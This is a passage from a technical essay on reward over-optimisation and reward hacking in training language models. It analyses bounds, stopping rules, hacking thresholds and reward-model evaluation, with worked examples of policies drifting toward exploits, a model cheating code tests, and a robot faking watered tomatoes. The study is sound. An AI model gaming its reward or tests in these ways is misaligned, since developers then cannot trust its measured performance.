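ΔJ_true / σ_true ≥ r d − √((1 − r²)(χ² − d²))

In the example this equals the actual gain in every row of the table. It is positive in exactly the same cases as the original bound, namely when

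d / √χ² > √(1 − r²)

The ratio on the left measures how much of the policy's movement went into raising the proxy, and it cannot exceed 1. It must be above 0.76 when r is 0.65, above 0.44 when r is 0.9 and above 0.14 when r is 0.99.

The correlation in the theorem pools all prompts, but the bound still holds in the earlier example with an easy and a hard prompt, where pooling hid the proxy's harm. In that example, training the policy to always give the answers with the higher proxy reward lowers the true reward by 0.050, and the bound allows a fall of up to 0.051. The proof still holds if we replace both rewards with their advantages, because an update doesn't change how often each prompt comes up.

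### Long answers

The bound is hard to use for language models because χ² can be very large. Suppose training changes the distribution of every token in a 1,000-token answer by a χ² of only 0.01, independently of the other tokens. The KL divergence for the whole answer is then about 5, but χ² is about 21,000, because 1 + χ² multiplies across tokens and 1.01^1,000 is about 21,000. With r = 0.9, the proxy would have to rise by more than 60 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any gain in the true reward.

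Ordinary training probably makes the ratio d / √χ² poor as well. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) calculates the largest reward gain possible for a given KL divergence, on a summarisation task and a safety task. PPO and GRPO achieved only a fraction of this gain, even after an extensive search over training settings. Generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to the limit at every divergence tested. These results use KL rather than χ², but they suggest that much of the policy change in reinforcement learning does not increase the reward.

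Monteiro Paes and colleagues also give a bound that uses the proxy's average error instead of its correlation. It compares a tilt by the proxy with an equally strong tilt by the true reward:

loss from using the proxy ≤ C σ_true × (root-mean-square error under the base policy)

The constant C depends on the strength of the tilt. In the three-answer example, the rest of the right-hand side is 0.018. The actual loss is 0.017 at η = 1 and 0.43 at η = 10, so C must be at least 0.95 and 24 respectively. A small average error is therefore reassuring only if the policy stays close to where it started.

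The paper uses the bound to explain why averaging several reward models helps. If the errors of n models are independent and have mean zero, the loss shrinks as 1/√n. Averaging does not remove an exploit that works on every model in the same way, and the paper leaves such systematic errors to future work.

### Training with the bound as a penalty

A developer can also maximise the bound directly. Dropping the constants leaves the objective

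J_proxy − λ √χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²)

Nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly in a large environment. *Correlated Proxies* therefore trains a second network to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and derives w from its output. The experiments cover the traffic simulation and four other tasks:

- In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
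- In a simulation of patients with diabetes, the policy doses insulin. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of the insulin.
- A language model with 1.4 billion parameters answers instructions. The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and standing in a sprinkler makes all of them look watered.

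The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, using each method's best penalty strength. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
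| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The two χ² penalties are identical for the language model, because each answer is a single action. In the other tasks, penalising changes in occupancy worked better than penalising changes in actions, which can be small even when their effects are large. In the diabetes task, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step barely differs from the base policy in its actions, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in tasks with many steps.

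The occupancy penalty recovered more than 80% of the gain from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task.

On the language model, training with the χ² penalty improved on the base policy at every penalty strength from 0.0008 to 0.08. Training with the KL penalty did so at only two of the nine strengths tested, 0.025 and 0.08. When another language model compared answers from the best version of each with the base policy's answers, the χ² version won 52.8% of the time and the KL version 51.5%. Both gains are small, and one of the five KL runs won only 12% of the time.

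These results are better evidence that the penalty works than that the bound predicts the gain in true reward. The experiments compare training methods and don't check the guaranteed gain against the actual one. Choosing the best penalty strength for each method also requires knowing the true rewards. In the traffic, glucose and tomato tasks, the best λ was 0.2 σ_proxy, which the formula gives only when r is 0.98. For a less accurate proxy, the formula would have given a heavier penalty than the one that worked best.

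That isn't always safe in practice either. The formula never gives a λ above σ_proxy, and with λ set to σ_proxy, any policy that scores better than the base policy on the penalised objective must also have a higher true reward. In the glucose task, the true reward at that setting was −113, well below the base policy's −73. Taken at face value, this means training made its own objective worse, presumably because the second network's estimate of χ² was off. A developer therefore still has to check the trained policy, since the theorem only covers the one training is supposed to find.

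### Rewards as directions

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar condition geometrically. They treat an occupancy measure as a point with one coordinate for each state-action pair. The points for all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Expected reward is linear in these coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to a direction, and maximising it means finding the point of the polytope farthest in that direction. The angle θ between two rewards, measured within the polytope, is zero exactly when they rank all policies identically.

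The picture gives a simple account of over-optimisation. Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the proxy's own direction, so the true reward also rises if θ is below 90 degrees. Eventually the path reaches a face, where the probability of some action has dropped to zero, and has to follow that face. The path now makes an angle with the proxy's direction, and if that angle plus θ exceeds 90 degrees, the true reward may start to fall. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so a fall becomes more likely as training continues.

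The path's angle can be calculated from the proxy alone, so a developer who has an upper limit on θ knows when to stop:

stop when ΔJ_proxy / ‖Δμ‖ < sin θ × ‖R_proxy‖

where ‖Δμ‖ is the distance moved in the last step and ‖R_proxy‖ is the length of the proxy's direction within the polytope. Up to that point, no true reward within the angle θ can have fallen. If training continues, at least one of them will. Among the policies along the path, the one at the stopping point has the best worst case.

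Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with an unrelated one in varying proportions. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs. The rule prevented every fall but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It lost this much because it protects against every possible true reward within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer sets the limit on θ too low.

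This condition has the same form as the one from the correlation bound. The correlation r is the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle, and √χ² is a distance. Both results guarantee an improvement when the proxy's gain per unit of distance is large enough compared with the sine. However, the correlation weights each behaviour by how often the base policy produces it, while the polytope weights all behaviours equally.

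In the three-answer example, the angle between the two rewards depends on the weighting. Under the base policy's weights it is 50 degrees. Under equal weights, the exploit counts as much as the plain answer and the angle is 113 degrees, so the stopping rule would forbid any training. With the repaired proxy the angle is 8 degrees, and the rule allows training to continue until the model always gives the good answer. Equal weighting is too pessimistic about the original proxy because it assumes that training can add probability to the exploit as easily as to a common answer. A tilt multiplies existing probabilities, so a rare exploit stays rare for a while and the true reward rises at first.

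### When the proxy fails to generalise

A more basic objection is that proxies fail because they lose all connection with the true reward once behaviour changes in kind, not because they approximate it poorly. If a proxy were within ε of the true reward everywhere, maximising it would give a true reward within 2ε of the best possible, and over-optimisation would hardly matter. In a well-known and possibly apocryphal story, officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras. The number of dead cobras was a good measure of progress until people began breeding cobras for the bounty.

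The objection applies most directly to the worst-case bound, because a proxy that is badly wrong anywhere has a large ε, which makes the bound uninformative. It applies much less to the trust-region bound, which already uses true advantages, although A_max must bound those advantages even in states that the old policy never visits.

The polytope partly addresses this problem because it gives unfamiliar behaviour the same weight as familiar behaviour. If a proxy breaks down over a large range of behaviour, its angle θ to the true reward is wide, even if the current policy never behaves that way. One therefore can't estimate θ from the policy's own outputs alone. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgement or from the amount of data behind a learned reward. But an expert would also have to grade kinds of answer that the model does not yet write, and if all of the data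 comes from ordinary behaviour, the estimate will probably be too low to serve as a safe limit on θ.

In theory, the correlation bound is the least vulnerable to errors in the proxy. It allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong about rare behaviour, and accounts for this by giving a weaker guarantee as χ² grows. If the updated policy does something the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Its weakness is that a developer has to estimate the correlation r from a sample.

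In the earlier case where the exploit appears once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 will probably miss it. The rewards then look perfectly correlated, and with r = 1 the penalty for distance is zero however large χ² is. For a tilt with η = 40, which raises the exploit's probability to 75%, the bound would guarantee a true gain of at least 0.70, more than any policy could achieve. The true reward falls by 0.30, which the bound allows when it uses the real correlation of 0.996.

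A cautious developer would therefore use the lowest correlation consistent with the sample. An exploit that occurs in 0.3% of answers has a 5% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000, and with an exploit that common the correlation would be 0.89. The bound then guarantees a gain in the true reward only if the proxy's rise, in standard deviations, is at least 46% of √χ².

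## Predictions carried over many updates

A developer can predict the effect of a training run, which can consist of hundreds or thousands of updates, in two ways. The first is to stop at intervals, have an expert label outputs of the current policy, predict the effect of the next stretch of training, and add up the predictions. The second is to label outputs of the base policy once and extrapolate to the end of the run. Repeated predictions follow the policy as it changes, but they need new expert labels at every stage, and the forecast for the whole run is complete only when the run is almost over. Extrapolation gives a forecast before training starts, when it is most useful, but it depends on how the proxy will behave on outputs that the base policy rarely produces.

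### The three-answer example along the tilt

Under an exponential tilt, the true reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward under the tilted policy. The linear forecast below keeps this covariance fixed at the base policy's value of 0.00972. The last column gives the sum of the covariances recalculated once per unit of η.

| η | Actual true reward | Linear forecast | With second-order term | Fresh covariances |
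|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.551 | 0.550 | 0.551 | 0.550 |
| 5 | 0.599 | 0.589 | 0.611 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.539 | 0.637 | 0.725 | 0.560 |
| 15 | 0.316 | 0.686 | 0.883 | 0.343 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.605 near η = 6.3, where the covariance reaches zero. The linear forecast has a constant slope, so it misses the subsequent fall. The freshly computed covariances turn negative at η = 7, and their running total stays within 0.03 of the true value.

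Fresh predictions require many more labelled outputs near the peak. Under the base policy, about 81 were enough to establish the covariance's sign. At η = 6, where the covariance is only 0.0024, the same test takes about 4,500, and at η = 7 it takes about 670. A developer who can't label that many will probably be late to notice that the true reward has started to fall, although little is lost in the first steps beyond a peak. Any bias in the estimates also carries into their running total. Ye and Benton recalculated their predictions at every step, and the total was still too high.

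The usual way to improve a linear forecast is to add the second-order term, which on a tilt is

½ η² E[ A_true A_proxy² ]

In the example, the second-order term is 0.00088 η². Including it cuts the error from 0.0009 to about 0.00002 at η = 1, but nearly doubles the error at η = 10. The covariance at first grows as η increases, from 0.0097 to 0.0131 at η = 3, because the good answer becomes more common. The second-order term extrapolates this growth indefinitely.

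### Why low-order terms miss a rare exploit

The term of order k depends mainly on the average of A_true A_proxy^k under the base policy, although products of lower-order averages also enter from the third order onwards. The exploit has a larger proxy advantage than the good answer, so its negative contribution to that average grows relative to the good answer's positive one, from 23% as large for k = 1 to 40% for k = 2, 69% for k = 3 and 121% for k = 4. The exploit therefore doesn't outweigh the good answer until the fourth order. Including terms up to the third order gives a forecast of 0.719 at η = 10, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.614, which is still too high. The series doesn't converge beyond η ≈ 11.6, so at η = 15 adding more terms would never settle on the right answer.

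A rarer exploit is even harder to detect from these averages. If its probability is 0.1% instead of 1%, and the plain answer's probability rises by the difference, the exploit contributes about a tenth as much to every average. But the tilt multiplies the exploit's probability relative to the good answer's by exp(0.2η), so the exploit still becomes more likely than the good answer, at η = 22.5 instead of 11.

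One can avoid the series altogether by reweighting. If a developer has n labelled outputs from the base policy, an estimate of the tilted policy's true reward is

Σ_i exp( η R_proxy(y_i) ) R_true(y_i) / Σ_i exp( η R_proxy(y_i) )

The reweighted estimate becomes exact as n grows, at any η. With a limited sample, it relies on the few outputs that get most of the weight. A common rule estimates the effective sample size by dividing n by 1 + χ². At η = 10, χ² is 13.7, so a sample of 1,000 has an effective size of about 68. The error can be worse if the exploit never appears in the sample, which has a 37% chance of happening with 100 outputs. If the other two answers then appear in their usual proportions, reweighting predicts a true reward of 0.834 at η = 10, but the actual value is 0.539.

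The series fails because it has too few terms. Reweighting fails because it doesn't have enough data, and only collecting more labels, or labelling samples with the highest proxy scores, can help with that.

### The hacking threshold

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses base-policy samples to find the turning point directly. The paper studies methods that select among a model's answers without changing its parameters. The simplest, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Soft best-of-n instead picks one of the n at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward).

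They define the hacking threshold as the largest selection strength beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. They first replace each proxy reward with its percentile u among the base policy's answers. For soft best-of-n, the threshold then satisfies

Cov( R_true, u ) = 0

under the selected distribution, which is the same condition that marks the peak of the tilt. For best-of-n, it satisfies

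∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n ln u) u^{n−1} du = 0

where r(u) is the average true reward of answers at percentile u. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with both scores and solves the relevant equation numerically.

In the three-answer example, best-of-n draws no exploits with probability 0.99ⁿ and only plain answers with probability 0.9ⁿ, so the expected true reward is 0.99ⁿ − ½ × 0.9ⁿ. This peaks at 0.760 when n = 17, compared with a peak of 0.605 for the tilt. The KL divergence from the base policy is 1.5 at the best-of-n peak and 0.53 at the tilt's. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, whereas the tilt gives the exploit extra weight for how far its score is ahead. A threshold calculated for one method therefore doesn't apply to another, even with the same policy and proxy.

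Khalaf and colleagues also claim that the expected true reward can turn at most once as selection gets stronger. Their theorem assumes a bounded true reward and a selection method that, as its strength increases, always shifts probability towards higher percentiles. Best-of-n meets this condition. The shape then depends on the slope of r(u) at the two ends:

| Slope at the lowest percentiles | Slope at the highest percentiles | Claimed effect of stronger selection |
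|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Steady improvement |
| Up | Down | Improvement, then decline |
| Down | Up | Decline, then improvement |
| Down | Down | Steady decline |

Whether reward hacking occurs depends on how the true reward behaves among the answers with the highest proxy scores, even by the account of researchers who call it inevitable. An inaccurate proxy doesn't necessarily cause the true reward to decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, which is wrong on every answer but still ranks them all correctly.

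The claim of a single turn is also too strong. When r(u) = 0.361u − 0.641u² + 0.333u³, which meets all the conditions, the expected true reward under best-of-n rises from 0.0501 at n = 1 to 0.0534 at n = 2, falls to 0.0502 at n = 10, and then climbs towards 0.0530. If the claim were true, it would rise steadily, because r(u) slopes upwards at both ends. The proof applies a theorem about averaging a fixed function to a function that changes with the selection strength. For best-of-n and for tilts, the expected true reward does turn at most once if r(u) turns at most once. That covers the three-answer example, in which the true reward goes from 0.5 to 1 to 0 as the proxy score increases. If r(u) turns more often, an algorithm that looks for a zero slope may return a minimum, such as the one near n = 10.

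Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune in two settings. In the artificial one, they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the true reward fall as the proxy rose, but only among the answers with the highest proxy scores. Even when this applied to just the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards.

In a more realistic setting, a large reward model trained on human preferences served as the true reward. Each much smaller proxy was trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs of answers labelled by this model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell, HedgeTune found the peak. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

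That comes to about ten million answers with true rewards, which no human expert could supply. The experiments are a fair test of whether the equation locates the peak when labels are plentiful. They are much weaker evidence of whether it would do so for a developer who has a thousand labels and faces an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

### Over-optimisation curves

An older approach fits a formula to measured true rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained proxies on its preferences. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, they fitted the gain in gold reward with

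best-of-n: d (α − β d)
reinforcement learning: d (α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on both the method and the proxy. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

These curves describe runs where the gold reward is already known. To use one as a forecast, a developer would have to fit it to the early part of a run, where β has little effect. A quarter of the way to the peak, the best-of-n curve is only one eighth below a straight line. If label noise makes the developer's estimate of β half its real value, the predicted peak is twice as far away as the real one. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't describe the first few updates.

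The first author, posting online as leogao, noted that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and concluded that KL divergence is not a reliable way to compare methods. A KL penalty during training didn't change the gold reward reached at a given divergence, so stopping early would have worked equally well. He was less confident of this result because it was sensitive to training settings. He also pointed out that the experiments leave out any mismatch between the gold reward and what people want.

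Two papers from 2026 bring these curves closer to being forecasts. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive the coefficients for a tilt from the base policy alone. Their formula is

gain ≈ A √KL + B KL

which has the same form as the best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. The coefficients are

A = √2 Cov( R_true, R_proxy ) / σ_proxy
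B = E[ A_true A_proxy² ] / σ_proxy² − (2/3) Cov( R_true, R_proxy ) E[ A_proxy³ ] / σ_proxy⁴

A also equals √2 times the true reward's standard deviation times the correlation between the two rewards. The formula for B corrects the second-order term for how KL divergence grows along the tilt.

In the three-answer example, A is 0.140 and B is −0.0096. At a KL divergence of 0.1, the formula predicts a gain of 0.043, and the actual gain is 0.040. At larger divergences, it has the same weakness as any second-order forecast. It places the peak at a KL divergence of 53, which is a hundred times too far. Tilting this policy cannot take the divergence above 4.6, where the model always gives the exploit. A best-of-n curve fitted to the tilt's actual peak would need β = 0.12, about 13 times the value estimated from the base policy. Choi and colleagues treat a negative B as a sign that gains are starting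 to level off, not as a prediction of a decline, and they test the formula only up to a KL divergence of 0.1.

The tests used datasets in which several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items, then predicted the average human rating of the other 70% as the weighting tilted towards items with high proxy scores. In most cases the proxy was one person's rating and the true reward was the average of the other raters' scores. In one experiment the proxy was the language model GPT-4o. The predictions were more accurate than those from A alone or from assuming no gain. However, the main tests tilt over all items together, so part of the gain can come from favouring some prompts over others, which training cannot do.

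They also ran a small training experiment with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. At the same KL divergence, the gain was about half that of the ideal tilt. A shortfall is expected because training by PPO or GRPO also achieves much less proxy reward than a tilt at the same KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that a developer can estimate both the proxy gain and the KL divergence of a tilt from base-policy samples alone, but forecasting a real run also requires a correction for the training method. One experiment with three random seeds, scored by a reward model instead of people, is too little evidence to set that correction at one half.

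Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, deal with something the 2022 paper left open, which is how the curves depend on the amount of data behind the proxy. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A proxy learned from M comparisons can then support a gain of at most

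σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence from the base policy and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The part of the limit that depends on K explains the square root in the older curves. A standard inequality bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and the best choice of t gives σ√(2K). The other part depends on how many answers the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log N). Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the base policy cannot raise the limit on the gain. This threshold grows slowly with data, because ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3.

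Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n or a tilt could reach. With the smallest proxy and best-of-n, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. With noisy comparisons, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M). The experiments firmly establish that the peak gold reward grows slowly with M, but the exact form of that growth is less certain. They included no policy training or human preferences.

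The theory also gives a ceiling on gains in true reward, but it doesn't predict when those gains will start to fall. In the construction that comes close to the ceiling, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder makes the expected true reward level off but never lowers it. Real reward models can do worse, and the amount of data alone doesn't determine when optimising a particular one will start to lower the true reward.

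### How an update changes later updates

Tilts and best-of-n don't account for how each update affects later ones. An update changes both the parameters at which later gradients are calculated and the outputs used to calculate them. Liu and colleagues include both effects in RL-IF, their method for estimating how removing one training record would affect the final policy.

Let δ be the difference that the removal makes to the parameters. For a record z in a batch of b records, with learning rate α and training loss ℓ, the difference starts as (α/b) ∇ℓ(z), because the model misses that part of the step. In a later round of training, gradient step j changes it to

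δ_j = ( I − α H_j ) δ_{j−1} + S_j δ_0

where I is the identity matrix and δ_0 is the difference at the start of the round, when the policy collected its data. H_j is the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how a change in the parameters alters the next gradient. S_j describes how it alters the data:

S_j = −α × average of ∇ℓ(x) ∇ log P(x)ᵀ

where P(x) is the probability that the policy collects record x. In the round that contained z, the data already exist, so the S_j term is absent. The record's score is the final value of δ multiplied by the gradient of a target, such as expected reward, at the end of training.

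The gradient products used for local attribution assume that δ stays the same after the first step, but it can change a lot. If we ignore the effect on data, a hundred later steps shrink δ to 37% of its initial size along a direction where αH is 0.01, and grow it to 2.7 times its initial size where αH is −0.01. In a simulated moon-landing task, Liu and colleagues found records that looked harmful over one round but helped over several.

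When Liu and colleagues ran their retraining test on the two simulated robots, dropping the S_j term made almost no difference, even though each changed policy collected new data. The correlations between scores and measured effects stayed at about 0.19 and 0.22.

That term seemed to matter more in FrozenLake, a small grid game, where Liu and colleagues removed single records. The correlation there was 0.69 with the full method, 0.46 without S_j and 0.54 for one-step products. The last two figures have standard errors of 0.16, so the advantage of the full method is uncertain. Liu and colleagues say the game's higher learning rate and flatter loss probably explain why the results differed from those for the robots. They do not determine when the effect on data becomes dominant.

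An update's effect on later data should matter for over-optimisation. In the three-answer example, the rewards never change, and the true reward starts to fall only because the policy produces the exploit more and more often. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that replaying the original later data cannot in general recover the full effect of a record, and gives a case in which the replayed effect and the full effect have opposite signs. Something similar could happen to the model that chooses between words and code. Suppose an early update rewards honest code, and the batches that followed happened to contain no code that cheats the tests. Replaying those batches makes the early update look beneficial. But a model that writes more code will also cheat more often in new batches, and the proxy will reward it for cheating.

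RL-IF needs the parameters and data from every later step, so it can calculate scores only after a training run has finished and cannot forecast the run. It predicts how removing data would change a stand-in for the final policy's expected reward, of the same kind that local attribution uses. Liu and colleagues prove that for small changes this stand-in moves with expected reward, provided the advantages are exact. As with local attribution, tracing the effect on the true reward requires true advantages, which here means a new set of true labels for the final policy's outputs.

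## Forecasts from scores of the reward model

The forecast that needs the fewest resources uses only the reward model, without any data from the training run. Developers collect a fixed set of comparisons, in which people have marked the best of two or more answers to each prompt. They expect the reward model that agrees with more of these judgements to train the better policy. The same comparisons can be reused for any number of reward models and policies without new labels.

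The usual score is ranking accuracy:

accuracy = share of comparisons with R_proxy(x, y⁺) > R_proxy(x, y⁻)

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. With several rejected answers, the preferred one must outscore them all.

Accuracy depends heavily on which answers the comparisons contain. In the three-answer example, the proxy correctly ranks the good answer above the plain one but gets both comparisons with the exploit wrong. If we draw pairs of different answers from the policy, 89% of the pairs contain a plain answer and a good one, so accuracy is 89%. On a benchmark that contains each of the three pairs equally often, its accuracy is 33%. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. The repaired proxy gets 100% on either set, although it undervalues the good answer.

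### How well accuracy predicted the loss

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the forecast with artificial reward models. They trained ten copies of Llama-3-instruct-8B as reward models and flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. Every model took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They optimised a policy against each reward model, by best-of-n and by PPO without a KL penalty, and measured how much of the possible gain each proxy achieved:

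share of gain = (true gain from training on the proxy) / (true gain from training on the true reward)

The table compares this share with the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of comparisons. The last row gives the mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy, with proxies ranked by the policies they produced.

| Agreement between accuracy and share of gain | Best-of-n | PPO |
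|---|---|---|
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.633 | 0.517 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.465 means that the more accurate of two proxies produced the better policy about 73% of the time. Picking one of nine proxies at random would give a mean reciprocal rank of 0.31, so accuracy is informative. But proxies with similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality. The design also favours accuracy, because the ten models share an architecture and differ mainly in the amount of label noise, whereas reward models from different developers differ in many other ways.

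Wen and colleagues tried to improve the forecast by changing the comparisons. Replacing the benchmark's answers with the policy's own made no consistent difference. The correlation rose from 0.610 to 0.648 for PPO, which is within the margin of error, and fell for best-of-n. The quality of the compared answers mattered more. The most useful comparisons were between middling and poor answers for best-of-n, and between very good and middling answers for PPO. This makes sense if PPO moves the policy further, into the range where only the ranking of good answers still matters. Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.642 to at most 0.688.

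They also worked out what accuracy would imply if the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. They solved their equations numerically, but the relation has a simple exact form. If r is the correlation of the two rewards, then

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

and each unit of proxy gained brings r² units of true reward. An accuracy of 85% would give r² = 0.79. Under these assumptions the true reward never falls, however hard one optimises the proxy. In the three-answer example, an accuracy of 89% would imply a correlation of 0.94, but the real one is 0.65, and the true reward does fall once the tilt is strong enough. Wen and colleagues saw both patterns in their best-of-n experiments. With one model as the true reward there was almost no decline, and with another nearly every proxy caused one, even where accuracies were similar.

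### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy weights every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues argue that the effect of an error depends on whether the output attracts probability during training. For policies with fixed features and exact gradients, they sort errors as follows.

| Error in the proxy | Usual effect on the true reward |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training can end at the bad output |
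| A bad output, likelier than the best one, gets a middling score | Harmful: training can stall at the bad output |
| An output other than the best gets a wrong score below the policy's average proxy reward | Harmless: the output doesn't attract probability |
| A very improbable output gets a wrong score | Harmless: the output has little influence on the gradient |
| A mediocre output, likelier than the best one, gets a low score | Helpful: training avoids a stall |

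The last row means that training on a wrong proxy can raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward. Because a plain gradient update scales each output's advantage by its probability, a likely, mediocre output can gain more probability than a rare, excellent one. Once the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time, advantages are close to zero and training nearly stops.

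Suppose a policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, and a mediocre and a bad answer 49.5% of the time each. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0. When the policy is trained on the true reward, the mediocre answer's logit at first grows 33 times as fast as the best answer's. The table shows the true reward as the policy takes many small steps along the exact gradient. The wrong proxy is identical to the true reward except that it gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0.

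| Total size of steps | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the wrong proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 78 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 5,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on the true reward cuts the best answer's probability to 0.07% before it recovers, and takes about 7,700 units to reach a true reward of 0.9. Training on the wrong proxy reaches the same true reward in 78 units. But if training stops at 50 units, the proxy's error is very harmful. Whether an error helps depends on how long training lasts, which no score of the reward model alone can reflect.

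Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be as long as one likes if the best output starts out rare enough. If its starting probability is p, training on the true reward takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), and training on the wrong proxy takes at most a constant times 1/p. The guaranteed ratio of the two times grows very slowly: making the best output a million times rarer raises it less than threefold. The actual ratio can grow much faster. If the best answer in the example starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the two times become roughly 830,000 and 680. (The theorem's formal conditions are narrower than the example and would limit the bad answer to 8% of outputs.)

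The stall is much milder under an exponential tilt. The policy reaches 0.9 at η = 19.5 with the true reward and at η = 6.2 with the wrong proxy, so the error still helps, but only by a factor of about three. Shang and colleagues show that the error can become harmful when the best and mediocre outputs have very similar features.

They tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B with prompts that imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point per constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier for the untrained model, training with partial credit could leave it satisfying only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. In the setting they highlight, however, the all-or-nothing reward taught both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With other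 pairs of constraints, partial credit worked well despite a large difference in difficulty.

### Do errors on improbable outputs matter?

The claim that errors on improbable outputs are harmless would be very convenient, because those are the errors that a small labelled sample misses. Shang and colleagues support it with a guarantee. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward differ only on outputs with total starting probability p, and by at most Δ. Training on either reward then produces policies within a total variation distance of ε (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) for as long as the total size of the steps is at most

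T = ln( 2ε / (Δ p) ) / (10 B²)

where B is the length of the longest feature vector. T grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

For example, a policy might give the plain answer 90% of the time, the good answer almost 10% of the time, and an exploit once in a million answers. The proxy reward is correct for the first two but is 1 instead of 0 for the exploit. With B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee lasts until T = ln(20,000)/10, or 0.99, and the true reward rises by about 0.004 in that time. If the exploit appeared once in a trillion answers, the guarantee would last until T = 2.4. The guarantee therefore ends before training has achieved anything worthwhile.

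But the guarantee is far too conservative for plain gradient training. We can calculate when the exploit becomes as common as the good answer under the original proxy, which scores the exploit at 1 and the good answer at 0.8.

| Exploit's starting probability | Plain gradient, total size of steps | Exponential tilt, η |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 650 | 11 |
| 0.01% | about 11 million | 34.5 |

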